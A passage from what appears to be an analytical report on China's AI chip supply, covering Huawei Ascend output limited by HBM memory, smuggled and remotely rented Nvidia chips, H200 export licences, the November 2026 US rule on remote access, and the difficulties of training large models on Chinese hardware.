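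The figure for Chinese HBM may also be too high. Each 950DT uses four stacks, so 240,000 chips need 960,000 working stacks. At a yield of 20%, CXMT and XMC would have to build almost 5 million. XMC is a smaller company whose HBM production nobody has confirmed, according to Tom's Hardware's review of the industry. But even if Huawei made none of these 950DTs in 2026, its total output would fall by only about 14%.

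The type of memory in the 950PR is also uncertain. Epoch AI thinks it is similar to the low-power memory in phones, partly because a purported photograph shows it too far from the processor to be HBM. But Tom's Hardware describes a card built on the 950PR as having 112 GB of HBM. If that were right and the memory came from China, Chinese HBM production would already be several times what Epoch AI assumes. CXMT's reported yields make such high production unlikely.

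### Output in 2027 and 2028

For later years, Epoch AI calculated what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. It used SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. It assumed that Huawei would get 75% of the resulting HBM in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese designers took more, and that turning a wafer into finished chips would take five months.

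The result is just under 1 million H100e in 2028, or about 1% of Nvidia's output. Output using only Chinese HBM would rise about eightfold from 2026 to 2028. The 2026 total of 880,000 H100e is not directly comparable with the 2028 figure because it also includes the foreign stockpile, smuggled memory and the 950PR.

Huawei's total output could therefore fall in 2027. If production of chips with Chinese HBM grew at a steady rate between the two years, it would be about 350,000 H100e in 2027. Another 750,000 chips like the 950PR would bring the total to about 730,000 H100e, still below the 2026 total. Huawei could avoid a drop by smuggling more HBM or by making more chips with slower memory, but those chips would not help much with training.

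By 2028, the speed of Huawei's chips becomes almost as large a handicap as its supply of memory. Epoch AI splits the gap with Nvidia, again counting only Chinese HBM, into two factors:

| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7× | 9× |
| Combined | about 200× | about 100× |

The second factor grows because Nvidia's newer chips are much faster with the same amount of memory. Huawei's Ascend 960DT will have 288 GB of memory and be about as fast as one H100. Nvidia's Rubin also has 288 GB, but is as fast as nearly nine H100s. So even if CXMT solved its yield problem and supplied Huawei with as much HBM as Nvidia gets, Huawei would produce only about a ninth of the computing power.

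Huawei could respond by putting less memory on each chip. Halving the memory per chip would make the same supply of HBM enough for twice as many chips, but SMIC would have to make twice as many processors. Large models would also be harder to train, since each chip could hold less of the model.

Smuggled HBM could greatly increase Huawei's output. In Epoch AI's extreme case, Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese factories, and its output rises to about 11 million H100e. That is 11% of Nvidia's output, but nearly twice what a frontier run would need in mid-2028 if growth continued at fourfold a year. Epoch AI calls this much smuggling implausible because the memory would cost more than $40 billion even at a low price.

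SMIC probably couldn't make enough processors for it either. The Ascend 960 uses the same N+3 process as the 950 and is twice as fast, so it probably needs about twice as much silicon. At the yields in the earlier table, 11 million Ascend 960s would take about 73,000 wafers a month, or nearly all the capacity that Patel and colleagues forecast for SMIC in 2027. Epoch AI acknowledges that its production figures are upper limits if processors or packaging run short first.

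Smuggling on a smaller scale seems more plausible. If Huawei smuggled as much HBM as it got from Chinese factories, its 2028 output would double to about 2 million H100e. The smuggled HBM would cost about $4 billion at Epoch AI's price, though Reuters' sources said HBM could cost several times more through unofficial channels.

### Why published estimates differ

Estimates of Huawei's output in 2026 range from about 155,000 to nearly 1.3 million H100e. The Institute for Progress (IFP) figures come from *AI and the American Dream* (Feith 2026), testimony to a US Senate committee. They are in B300-equivalents, which the table converts at 2.5 H100e each. The McGuire and SemiAnalysis figures are chip counts, which the table also converts to H100e.

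| Estimate for 2026 | Chips | H100e | Treatment of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis (September 2025) | 250,000–300,000 | 190,000–230,000 | Chinese HBM only |
| Institute for Progress | not given | 155,000–400,000 | not given |
| McGuire, median case (December 2025) | 1 million | 630,000 | No separate limit |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | 880,000 | Four sources of memory |
| McGuire, high case (December 2025) | 2 million | 1.27 million | No separate limit |

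SemiAnalysis's and Epoch AI's estimates of the number of chips differ by at least a factor of five, but the two roughly agree on how many chips Chinese HBM can support. Epoch AI thinks it will be enough for 240,000 Huawei chips in 2026. SemiAnalysis expected enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, which need twice as many stacks as the chips Epoch AI counts. The rest of the difference comes from other memory. SemiAnalysis expected the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025 and assumed no smuggling. It also considered slower memory but thought it unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei used slower memory anyway in the 950PR, which now makes up half of Epoch AI's total.

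McGuire started from published projections of Huawei's 2025 production and assumed rapid growth, reaching 2 million Ascend 950s (about 1 million H100e) in 2027 in his median case and 4 million (about 2 million H100e) in his high case. He chose generous numbers to show that Huawei would fall behind Nvidia even then, so his high case is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast. China could not make enough HBM in 2027 for even his median case.

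Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei would produce 805,000 finished chips in 2025 and expected output to fall to about 300,000 in 2026. McGuire also cites SemiAnalysis, but gives its 2025 estimate as 200,000 to 300,000. Starting from that lower figure would underestimate how much Huawei has already made.

The IFP range is low, which suggests that it leaves out much of the stockpile or the 950PR. Another forecast put all the compute China would acquire in 2026 at 320,000 B300-equivalents. Domestically produced Ascends made up about a quarter of that, or 200,000 H100e. The forecast also assumed that a shortage of HBM would limit production, and it counted Ascends made illegally abroad separately.

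Epoch AI's estimate is the most useful one for total output in 2026 because it includes chips that Huawei is known to be making. The low estimates are a better guide to what China could have made without foreign memory, and therefore a better starting point for 2027.

### Other Chinese chipmakers

Huawei's main Chinese competitors are Cambricon, Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin, in that order, according to CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026). Several startups also ship small numbers of chips. Hindustan Times reports that Alibaba will increasingly train its Qwen models on T-Head's hardware because of the new US restrictions.

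There is no good count of what these companies produce together. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of China's domestic AI computing power, which would put the others at about 220,000 H100e in 2026. Market shares suggest that the others produce more than that. Hindustan Times cites one estimate that Huawei had a fifth of the Chinese market for AI processors in 2025 and another that Chinese companies together supplied 40%. If the two estimates are comparable, the other Chinese companies together sold about as much as Huawei did.

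Growth at Cambricon and Huawei's other Chinese rivals adds less to the national total than it might seem, because they need the same HBM from CXMT and the same wafers from SMIC as Huawei does, so more memory for Cambricon leaves less for Huawei. Combining chips from several companies in a single training run would also be harder than using one type.

The Swiss bank UBS thinks Chinese companies could supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors by 2028. That share could rise without a large increase in production if China bought fewer foreign chips, which US and Chinese policies both encourage.

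### Huawei's roadmap

In September 2026, Huawei published new specifications and release dates. The table lists them as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, along with two columns calculated from them. The last column shows how much computing power Huawei gets from its memory.

| Chip | Planned release | H100e (8-bit) | Memory | Bandwidth (TB/s) | H100e per 1,000 GB |
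|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Q1 2026 | 0.5 | 128 GB | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| Ascend 950DT | Q4 2026 | 0.5 | 144 GB | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Ascend 960DT | Q1 2027 | 1.0 | 288 GB | 9.6 | 3.5 |
| Ascend 960PR | Q3 2027 | 1.0 | 192 GB | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 1.8 | 288 GB | 14.4 | 6.3 |
| Ascend 980 (preliminary) | 2029 | 3.6 | 384 GB | 38.4 | 9.5 |
| Nvidia Rubin R200 | Q4 2026 | 8.8 | 288 GB | 19.2 | 31 |

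The main change is that the 960DT will come out in the first quarter of 2027, whereas the September 2025 roadmap had the Ascend 960 in the fourth. The 960DT should be a much better training chip than the 950DT, with twice the speed and more than twice the memory bandwidth. It is about as fast as Nvidia's H200 when the H200 performs every calculation. Tom's Hardware rates it at half the H200's speed because it uses an H200 figure that applies only when the chip can skip half the calculations.

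Launching the 960DT earlier will not give China more computing power as long as HBM is the bottleneck. Epoch AI thinks that the 950DTs made in 2026 have 96 GB of HBM rather than 144 GB, because CXMT's shorter stacks fit that version. A 960DT would be twice as fast as the 96 GB version but need three times as much memory, so Huawei would get about a third less computing power from the same supply of HBM. A given training run would need fewer chips, though, and each would hold more of the model. The 970 is the first HBM chip on the roadmap that would provide more computing power per gigabyte of HBM than the 96 GB 950DT, and Epoch AI expects it only in the last quarter of 2028.

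Huawei says it is short of capacity. Eric Xu, its rotating chairman, said in September that the company could not meet demand in China and so had no plans for a full international launch. Reuters reported the same month that Huawei, Cambricon and two other companies had raised their chip prices by 20–50%, as the cost of memory made it harder to increase production.

### The case for faster growth

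Optimists about Chinese production point first to how quickly China is adding factories. The Tom's Hardware article *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* describes a plan, reported by Nikkei, to reach about 100,000 advanced wafers a month within one or two years and add another 500,000 by 2030. MERICS, a German research institute, says SMIC began testing a Chinese-made lithography machine for 7-nanometre chips in September 2025. If such machines worked well in production, SMIC would depend less on foreign suppliers.

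Huawei is also building its own factories. Patel and colleagues estimate that it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. They cite reports that factories they believe Huawei owns could together produce more than SMIC by 2026. Two other companies linked to Huawei, PengXinWei and Dongguan Guangmao, are building pilot lines for advanced chips.

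There is reason to doubt the official timetable. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said in early 2026 that some of the equipment the company had bought might stand idle that year because it had been unable to get the machines that go with it. In March 2026, Tom's Hardware still described SMIC as the only Chinese company able to make 7-nanometre chips. SMIC's revenue kept rising, to a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter, but *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) attributes much of the unexpected demand to power, controller and specialty memory chips for AI equipment, which are not AI processors.

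More processor factories would not solve the immediate problem, which is a shortage of HBM. Patel and colleagues calculated that China could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had had HBM for all its processors, compared with about 300,000 without foreign HBM. The higher output would be about 3.8 million H100e, more than four times what Epoch AI expects, but would take all of China's advanced processor capacity.

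The optimists' case for 2027 and 2028 therefore depends mainly on CXMT. It already has capacity for far more memory wafers than Huawei needs, and is building factories that could double that capacity to more than 600,000 wafers a month. It stockpiled years' worth of tools before the controls, and according to Patel and colleagues it can still buy leading equipment from Japan for the vertical connections. If CXMT improved its yields and converted its production lines a year sooner than Epoch AI assumes, Huawei could make about 1 million H100e with Chinese HBM in 2027, instead of about 350,000.

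## Foreign chips: bought, smuggled and rented abroad

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese developers had access to about 2.8 million H100e around the end of 2025. Chinese-made chips provided about a third of that compute. The rest came from foreign chips that Chinese companies had bought legally, smuggled into the country or rented in data centres abroad. In November 2026 the United States introduced a rule meant to end most of the renting.

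### The total

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, counted the chips from each source separately:

| Source | Median (H100e) | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |
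| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 100% |

The figure for legal imports is the most reliable, because the companies that sold the chips publish their revenues. But almost half of it is Nvidia's H20, which has about 15% of the H100's speed. Nvidia designed the H20 to meet the 2023 limits and sold about 1.5 million in China before a ban in April 2025. It has a lot of memory bandwidth, so it is good at serving models to users, but its low speed makes it a poor choice for a large training run.

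A second ChinaTalk analyst started instead from the compute that Chinese companies would need to train and serve their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. The agreement is somewhat reassuring because the two analysts compared results only after they had finished. But both estimates involve a lot of guesswork, and ChinaTalk is confident only that the total is right to within an order of magnitude.

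About 1.8 million of the 2.8 million H100e were inside China. That is 9% of the roughly 20 million H100e that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide, close to Epoch AI's figure of about 10% for China. Including the rented chips, China's share is 14%.

Huawei's expected output for 2026 and Epoch AI's allowance for other Chinese chipmakers would together add about 1.1 million H100e to the stock, bringing the total inside China to about 2.9 million by the end of the year. This total excludes foreign chips that arrived in 2026 and still counts old chips that have failed, because ChinaTalk did not subtract them.

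### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates a higher smuggled total than ChinaTalk does, with a median of 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025 and a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about as much compute as xAI had at the time.

Epoch AI estimated the quantity in two ways. It first added up the cases alleged in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 280,000 H100e. It discounted these because courts have not yet ruled on most of them and some of the chips may never have reached China. It then scaled the result up, assuming that only about a quarter of all smuggling becomes known, which gave a median of 530,000 H100e.

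The other estimate is based on the market for banned chips inside China. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers that journalists had found by the number of chips a seller might handle in a year, then added an allowance for chips that never pass through such sellers. The median was 700,000, with an even wider range. Epoch AI gave more weight to the estimate from alleged cases, but the combined median is still closer to 700,000 because the long upper tails of both distributions pull the average up.

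The least certain input is the share of smuggling that comes to light, which Epoch AI thinks could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. Two cases also make up about 90% of the alleged total, so a single new indictment or acquittal could change the estimate a good deal. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e when prosecutors announced one large case.

Epoch AI and ChinaTalk disagree more about how fast the smuggled chips were than about how many there were. Epoch AI thinks about half of those smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each with more than twice the computing power of an H100, whereas ChinaTalk assumed more of them were H100s. Their ranges overlap almost completely, so the difference is not a reason to reject either estimate.

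These chips may be of limited use for a large run. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia would not service a cluster of smuggled chips, and says it is unclear how well other engineers could repair one. But a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times says China has built several large clusters with smuggled hardware, including Blackwells. Industry insiders told the newspaper that these clusters fall far short of what Chinese developers need for training.

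Some technical evidence also suggests that Chinese developers train on banned chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes a study that found numerical patterns typical of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips in the published parameters of leading Chinese models. The patterns can identify the type of chip but not its location, so the developers may have rented the Blackwells abroad.

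By Epoch AI's median estimates, smuggling tripled from about 160,000 H100e in 2024 to about 480,000 in 2025. That pace may be hard to keep up. Prosecutors have broken up several large operations, and Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it had deployed technology to track where its chips are, according to Hindustan Times. But Epoch AI attributes part of the 2025 growth to the H20 ban, which gave Chinese companies more reason to smuggle. The new limits on renting could do the same.

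### Chips rented abroad

For three years Chinese companies could rent chips that they were not allowed to buy. Since November 2023, suppliers have needed a US licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, including its subsidiaries abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, repeated this in guidance in May 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). But most of the industry thought no licence was needed if, for example, a Malaysian company owned the chips and a Chinese developer used them remotely. BIS had advised that selling computing capacity was a service outside its rules.

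Nobody outside the industry knows how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say. It estimated the total at about 1 million H100e by adding up the projects it could find, mostly in Southeast Asia, and including an allowance for those it couldn't. The largest uncertainty is the size of a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves Oracle and TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

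King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, set an upper and a lower bound on the compute Chinese companies rent. The upper bound starts from the 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting chips that went to China or to companies that do not rent them out leaves about 16 million. Removing the chips that serve American frontier labs leaves 11 million, and a closer look at the smaller buyers reduces this to about 9 million. That is the total available to all renters, so Chinese companies must use much less. The lower bound of 670,000 H100e comes from press reports of actual rentals, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to this lower bound.

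The Institute for Progress, according to Hindustan Times, attributes nearly a quarter of China's supply to remote access and a fifth to smuggling. ChinaTalk puts the shares at 36% and 16%. Replacing ChinaTalk's remote access figure with King's lower bound, and its smuggling figure with Epoch AI's median, removes much of the difference. The total then falls slightly, to 2.7 million H100e, with remote access and smuggling each providing about a quarter.

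Chinese developers can probably use rented chips for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts this because of the delay in sending data between China and the data centre, but during training the chips mainly exchange data with one another. If they are all in Johor, the distance to Beijing hardly matters. The Wall Street Journal reports that many Chinese labs have trained their models in Malaysia and Indonesia. Rented chips may be more valuable for training than their share of the total suggests, since many are Blackwells, which no Chinese company can legally import.

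### The H200 sales

The H200 is the fastest chip that the United States has agreed to let Nvidia sell to China. It is as fast as the H100 and has more memory. President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow the sales. The following month, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusing licences for such sales with a review of each application. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), the main technical limit is a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and AMD's MI325X about 20,900, while the B200 has 36,000 and remains banned.

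The policy capped sales to China at half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use, required an independent US laboratory to test the chips, and imposed a 25% tariff on them, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Suppliers still applied to sell 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026. BIS approved 879,868 of them, according to *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026), which cites records published by a congressional committee. Several of the largest buyers received approval for 75,000 chips from a single supplier.

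Very few of these chips reached China. None had arrived by May, and in July a Commerce Department official told Congress that shipments had begun but were very small, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). By then the obstacle was Beijing, which was restricting imports to make Chinese companies buy domestic chips. Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China, and that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. On 17 November, Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping the chips to China.

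Nvidia also said it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. That would be about 96,000 chips at about $25,000 each, the manufacturer's price for H100s in Epoch AI's smuggling data. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth $15 billion at the same price, so either Nvidia had not yet booked most of them as sales or the reported number is too high. Probably between 30,000 and 100,000 chips had entered mainland China by November, which is small compared with Huawei's output.

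But large sales would make a big difference. The 600,000 chips would add a third to the compute that China had at home at the end of 2025. In a single cluster at 35% utilisation, they could perform 3.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in six months at 16-bit precision, or 6.5 × 10²⁷ at 8-bit. The lowest projection for the largest training run of mid-2027 falls between the two, at 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The 3.4 million chips that suppliers applied to sell would provide nearly twice China's end-2025 domestic compute.

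A change of policy could add more compute in a few months than Chinese factories will make in a year, but both governments would have to agree. Washington approved the chips while Beijing was turning them away, and by the time Chinese developers needed them most, Nvidia had stopped selling. The stock in Hong Kong is the exception, if it is as large as Reuters reported, because Beijing could let those chips in without new shipments from Nvidia.

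### The November 2026 rule

BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, an interim final rule, on 16 November 2026. It took effect on 19 November, before the end of a 60-day comment period. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if they know the data centre gives, or will give, companies headquartered in China more than 12 million TPP of computing power. The same applies to companies headquartered in Macau and in other countries under a US arms embargo.

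The threshold is low. National Law Review (2026) calculates that 758 H100s, 334 B200s or 223 B300s would exceed it. At 35% utilisation and 16-bit precision, 758 H100s would perform about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. That is less than half of GPT-4's training compute and about a sixtieth of Grok 4's.

Linked data centres count together towards the threshold. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes them as separate sites whose networks let them operate as a single pool. A training run spread over many sites would need such links, so a Chinese developer cannot get around the threshold simply by renting 700 chips in each of a hundred places. Small rentals at unconnected sites would still be useful for experiments or for serving users.

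The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a data centre switches from serving permitted customers to serving Chinese ones above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence. Data centres that were already serving such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue. *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* (Lin, 2026) reports that BIS guidance of 1 December gives the deadline as 17 February 2027. BIS will consider each application on its merits. A developer with a run under way on rented chips therefore had about three months to finish it.

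Some may not have had even that. BIS now argues that its 2023 rule already required a licence when a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it has invited companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Many of the clusters built for a single Chinese tenant would have needed a licence under this interpretation.

The rule also requires suppliers to get a licence before sending any advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. US-headquartered companies are exempt if their suppliers report monthly. Another part of the rule makes it harder for Chinese companies to have their own chip designs made abroad. Samsung and TSMC halted some shipments to Chinese customers after the rule came out, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000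 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*.

The rule has two notable gaps. A data centre can provide any amount of compute for recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a user sees, as long as the supplier notifies BIS and the system does not generate new content. This helps companies such as ByteDance, but it helps them train language models only if it frees other chips for that purpose. The second gap is larger. National Law Review notes that the text of the rule does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips in an American data centre, because those chips have not been exported.

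### How well the rule may work

Daniel Nishball of SemiAnalysis told the Wall Street Journal that the rule would close off most remote access for Chinese labs. There are good reasons to think so. A data centre that refuses to name its customers puts its supplier at risk, because BIS will presume that the supplier knew of the forbidden use. Few operators will want to lose their supply of Nvidia chips for one customer. A firm from a third country that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company also counts as Chinese under the rule, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

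The legal basis is less secure. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over cloud services, apparently because it thought it lacked that power. Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale also finds that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition the 90-day licences are supposed to lift. A company with enough money at stake could challenge BIS in court, though suppliers may well prefer to comply while the case is heard.

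Enforcement will depend on identifying the real customer. Industry insiders told the Wall Street Journal that Chinese companies were already looking for ways to rent chips in the United States and Europe through local firms with no obvious link to China. They said this was risky and that clusters large enough to train a new model would be hard to find. Guo Shan of Hutong Research, a consultancy, thinks middlemen may be able to lease capacity in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan. A few thousand chips are easier to hide this way than the several hundred thousand a frontier run needs, so evasion would probably help more with research than with the largest runs.

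BIS could also grant licences generously. It has not said how it will decide, and American policy on chips for China changed direction several times between 2023 and 2026. For now the pressure is towards tighter controls. The rule followed a scandal about links between Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, and a businesswoman under investigation over chip smuggling. Congress is also considering several stricter bills.

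If remote access ended completely, China would lose between a quarter and just over a third of the compute it had at the end of 2025, as well as the growth it could have expected. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rules could cost Nvidia $44–62 billion in data-centre revenue over the next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). At the $15,000–18,000 per H100e implied by Epoch AI's two largest smuggling cases, that revenue equals 2.5 to 4 million H100e. Some of those chips would have served customers with no connection to China, but even if only half had served Chinese companies, the lost growth would exceed all the compute ChinaTalk thinks they were renting before.

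### The first effects on Chinese developers

Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, appears to be the most exposed. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times, cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations who says the company rents the chips it trains on and prefers foreign providers. If it lost all access to chips abroad, Moonshot would expect the gap between major models to grow from six months to a year or more. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then arrive around the middle of 2027. The Information reported that Moonshot had already dropped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

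Zhipu (Z.ai) is late with GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters that it had planned to release in November. The new rule cannot explain much of the delay, since it took effect only on 19 November. One of Reuters' sources attributed part of the delay to American companies' measures against distillation. The same source said the rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

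These two causes are easy to confuse. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin that the measures against distillation mainly affect post-training, and therefore the smaller updates released between flagship models. He expects the limits on renting chips to affect the large pre-training runs for the flagships. If he is right, most of the effect of the rental limits will show up in 2027.

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts on 18 November that the rule would probably slow work on the company's next model, as The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue* reports. Tencent expected little harm to its cloud business, which mostly serves models and can do so on Chinese chips. ServerNews' *Tencent* reports that Oracle also withdrew in November from a deal to rent Tencent 100,000 chips. Even if these were only H100s, they could have completed a training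 run the size of Grok 4's in under six months.

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said the company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group says Alibaba and Moonshot are the developers that rely most on foreign data centres. ByteDance may also be affected, because bankers are reconsidering a loan to Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company that was to buy Nvidia chips for ByteDance to use.

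Most of these claims come from unnamed sources, and a company that is behind schedule has a reason to blame American policy. But the claims are consistent with signs of a compute shortage that predate the rule. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions after it released Kimi K3 in July, and engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the Wall Street Journal that a lack of compute had repeatedly slowed their work over the past year.

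The largest companies can wait more easily. Hindustan Times reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have stockpiled many advanced Nvidia chips, and they are first in line for the best Chinese ones. Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek have no other profitable business and need new models to attract investors. Moonshot plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training, and DeepSeek is already training its next flagship, V5, on Huawei's Ascends.

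## How well Chinese chips can train large models

Developers have trained capable language models entirely on Chinese chips, but the largest such runs with a known size used only about 10²⁵ FLOP, half of GPT-4's training compute and a fiftieth of Grok 4's. The chips also deliver less computing power in training than their peak speeds suggest. Meituan's LongCat-2.0, the best-known of these models, was probably trained at about 20% of its chips' peak speed on average, compared with a typical 35%.

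### What slows down a large run

A model with a trillion parameters does not fit on one chip, so developers split it over many chips, which pass intermediate results to one another. They also run several copies of the model in parallel on different text and combine the copies' corrections to the parameters before the next step. Chips sit idle when any of this data arrives late.

Most large Chinese models make this harder because they are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and the model sends each token to only a few of them. This saves much of the arithmetic but adds traffic between chips, because the experts are on different chips. If some experts receive more tokens than others, the chips that hold the rest sit idle.

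Huawei's *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes training a 718-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on about 6,000 of the company's own Ascend chips. An early version of the system reached 18.9% utilisation on 4,000 chips. Huawei's engineers then raised utilisation to 30% by sending more traffic over the fast links inside each machine, overlapping communication with calculation, and moving busy experts between chips.

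Dense models, which use every parameter for every token, are easier to train efficiently. Huawei's *Pangu Ultra* (2025) reports more than 50% utilisation for a dense model with 135 billion parameters on 8,192 Ascends. The main difficulty was that chips holding later layers had to wait for those holding earlier ones, but better scheduling cut this idle time from 30% to 7%. The dense model's utilisation is a poor guide to what a frontier developer would get, because a mixture of experts at 30% utilisation finishes sooner than a dense model at 50% if it needs less than 60% of the arithmetic.

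Memory can limit a chip by being too slow or too small. On paper, Huawei's Ascend chips are not especially weak on memory speed. The 910C has 40% of the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's B300 but only 30% of its arithmetic speed, so it has more bandwidth per operation. Even the 950PR, which has slower memory, matches the B300 in bandwidth per operation. The 950PR makes up half of Huawei's 2026 chips and is meant for processing prompts. It may be more useful for training than that purpose suggests, though only an actual training run could settle this.

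Memory shortages have caused more trouble. Meituan called memory the main bottleneck for LongCat-2.0, according to Tech Buzz China, because each of its chips had less than the 80 GB of an Nvidia H800. Huawei's engineers faced the same problem with Pangu Ultra MoE. They saved memory by recalculating some intermediate results when needed and temporarily moving others to the host computer. Both methods took some extra time.

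Failures are the other large source of delay. One broken chip or cable can stop thousands of chips, and the developer then has to restart from the last saved copy of the model. If each chip failed once in five years, a cluster of 50,000 would have a failure about every 53 minutes. Weaker chips make this worse because a developer needs more of them to get the same computing power. A cluster of 910Cs needs more than three times as many chips as a cluster of B300s with the same peak speed.

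Huawei and Meituan have not published failure rates that can be compared with Nvidia's. Meituan reportedly cut daily failures by more than 70%, but that figure is hard to interpret without the starting rate. Tech Buzz China attributes the same improvement to Huawei.

### Moving from CUDA to CANN

Developers program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, a set of tools that AI companies have helped improve for many years. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, came out in 2018 and is much less mature. Developers who move to Huawei's Ascend chips have to replace their operators, the small programs that each perform one type of calculation, and the software that moves data between chips. They then have to find out why some of the replacements are slow or give slightly wrong answers.

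Tech Buzz China reports that Meituan used operators that give the same result every time they repeat a calculation, so that errors would be easier to trace. If the results differ, the hardware is probably at fault rather than the model. BestHub's *Beyond DeepSeek V4*, a repost of an article about LongCat-2.0, concludes that Chinese chips can match international standards of correctness and numerical precision, even though they have less memory and bandwidth.

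Tuning the software also makes a run much faster. xyzlabs, in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, reports that Meituan raised utilisation 1.5-fold, to over 30%, which implies that it started at about 20%. Huawei started at a similar level, 18.9%, with Pangu Ultra MoE. Without the tuning, both teams' runs would have taken 50–60% longer.

Engineering time is harder to quantify, but most of it does not grow with the number of chips. A developer writes an operator once, whether it runs on 5,000 chips or 500,000, so the work matters less for one very large run than for a small company training a small model. Developers do have to repeat the work whenever the model's design changes. Huawei avoided some of this work by choosing a design that suited the chip. It simulated about 10,000 versions of Pangu Ultra MoE and found, for example, that one with 61 layers would train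 almost 15% faster than an otherwise identical one with 66.

CANN is also becoming easier to use. Epoch AI notes that the Ascend 950 supports the programming style CUDA is built on, which earlier Ascends did not, and that Huawei has published the code of many CANN components. As more Chinese developers train on Ascends, they will find more problems for Huawei to fix. The US rule on renting chips abroad probably speeds this up by pushing developers towards Ascends.

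### Huawei's answer: larger networks

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting far more of them in one fast network. Nvidia's equivalent is a rack of 72 chips. The table gives the bandwidth in one direction, and the computing power is calculated from each chip's peak speed.

| System | Chips | H100e | Bandwidth per chip (TB/s) | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 290 | 0.4 | Shipping |
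| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 4,100 | 1.0 | Q4 2026 |
| Huawei Atlas 960 SuperPoD | 15,488 | 15,500 | 1.1 | Q4 2027 |
| Nvidia NVL72 (B300) | 72 | 180 | 0.9 | Shipping |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Rubin) | 72 | 630 | 1.8 | Second half of 2026 |

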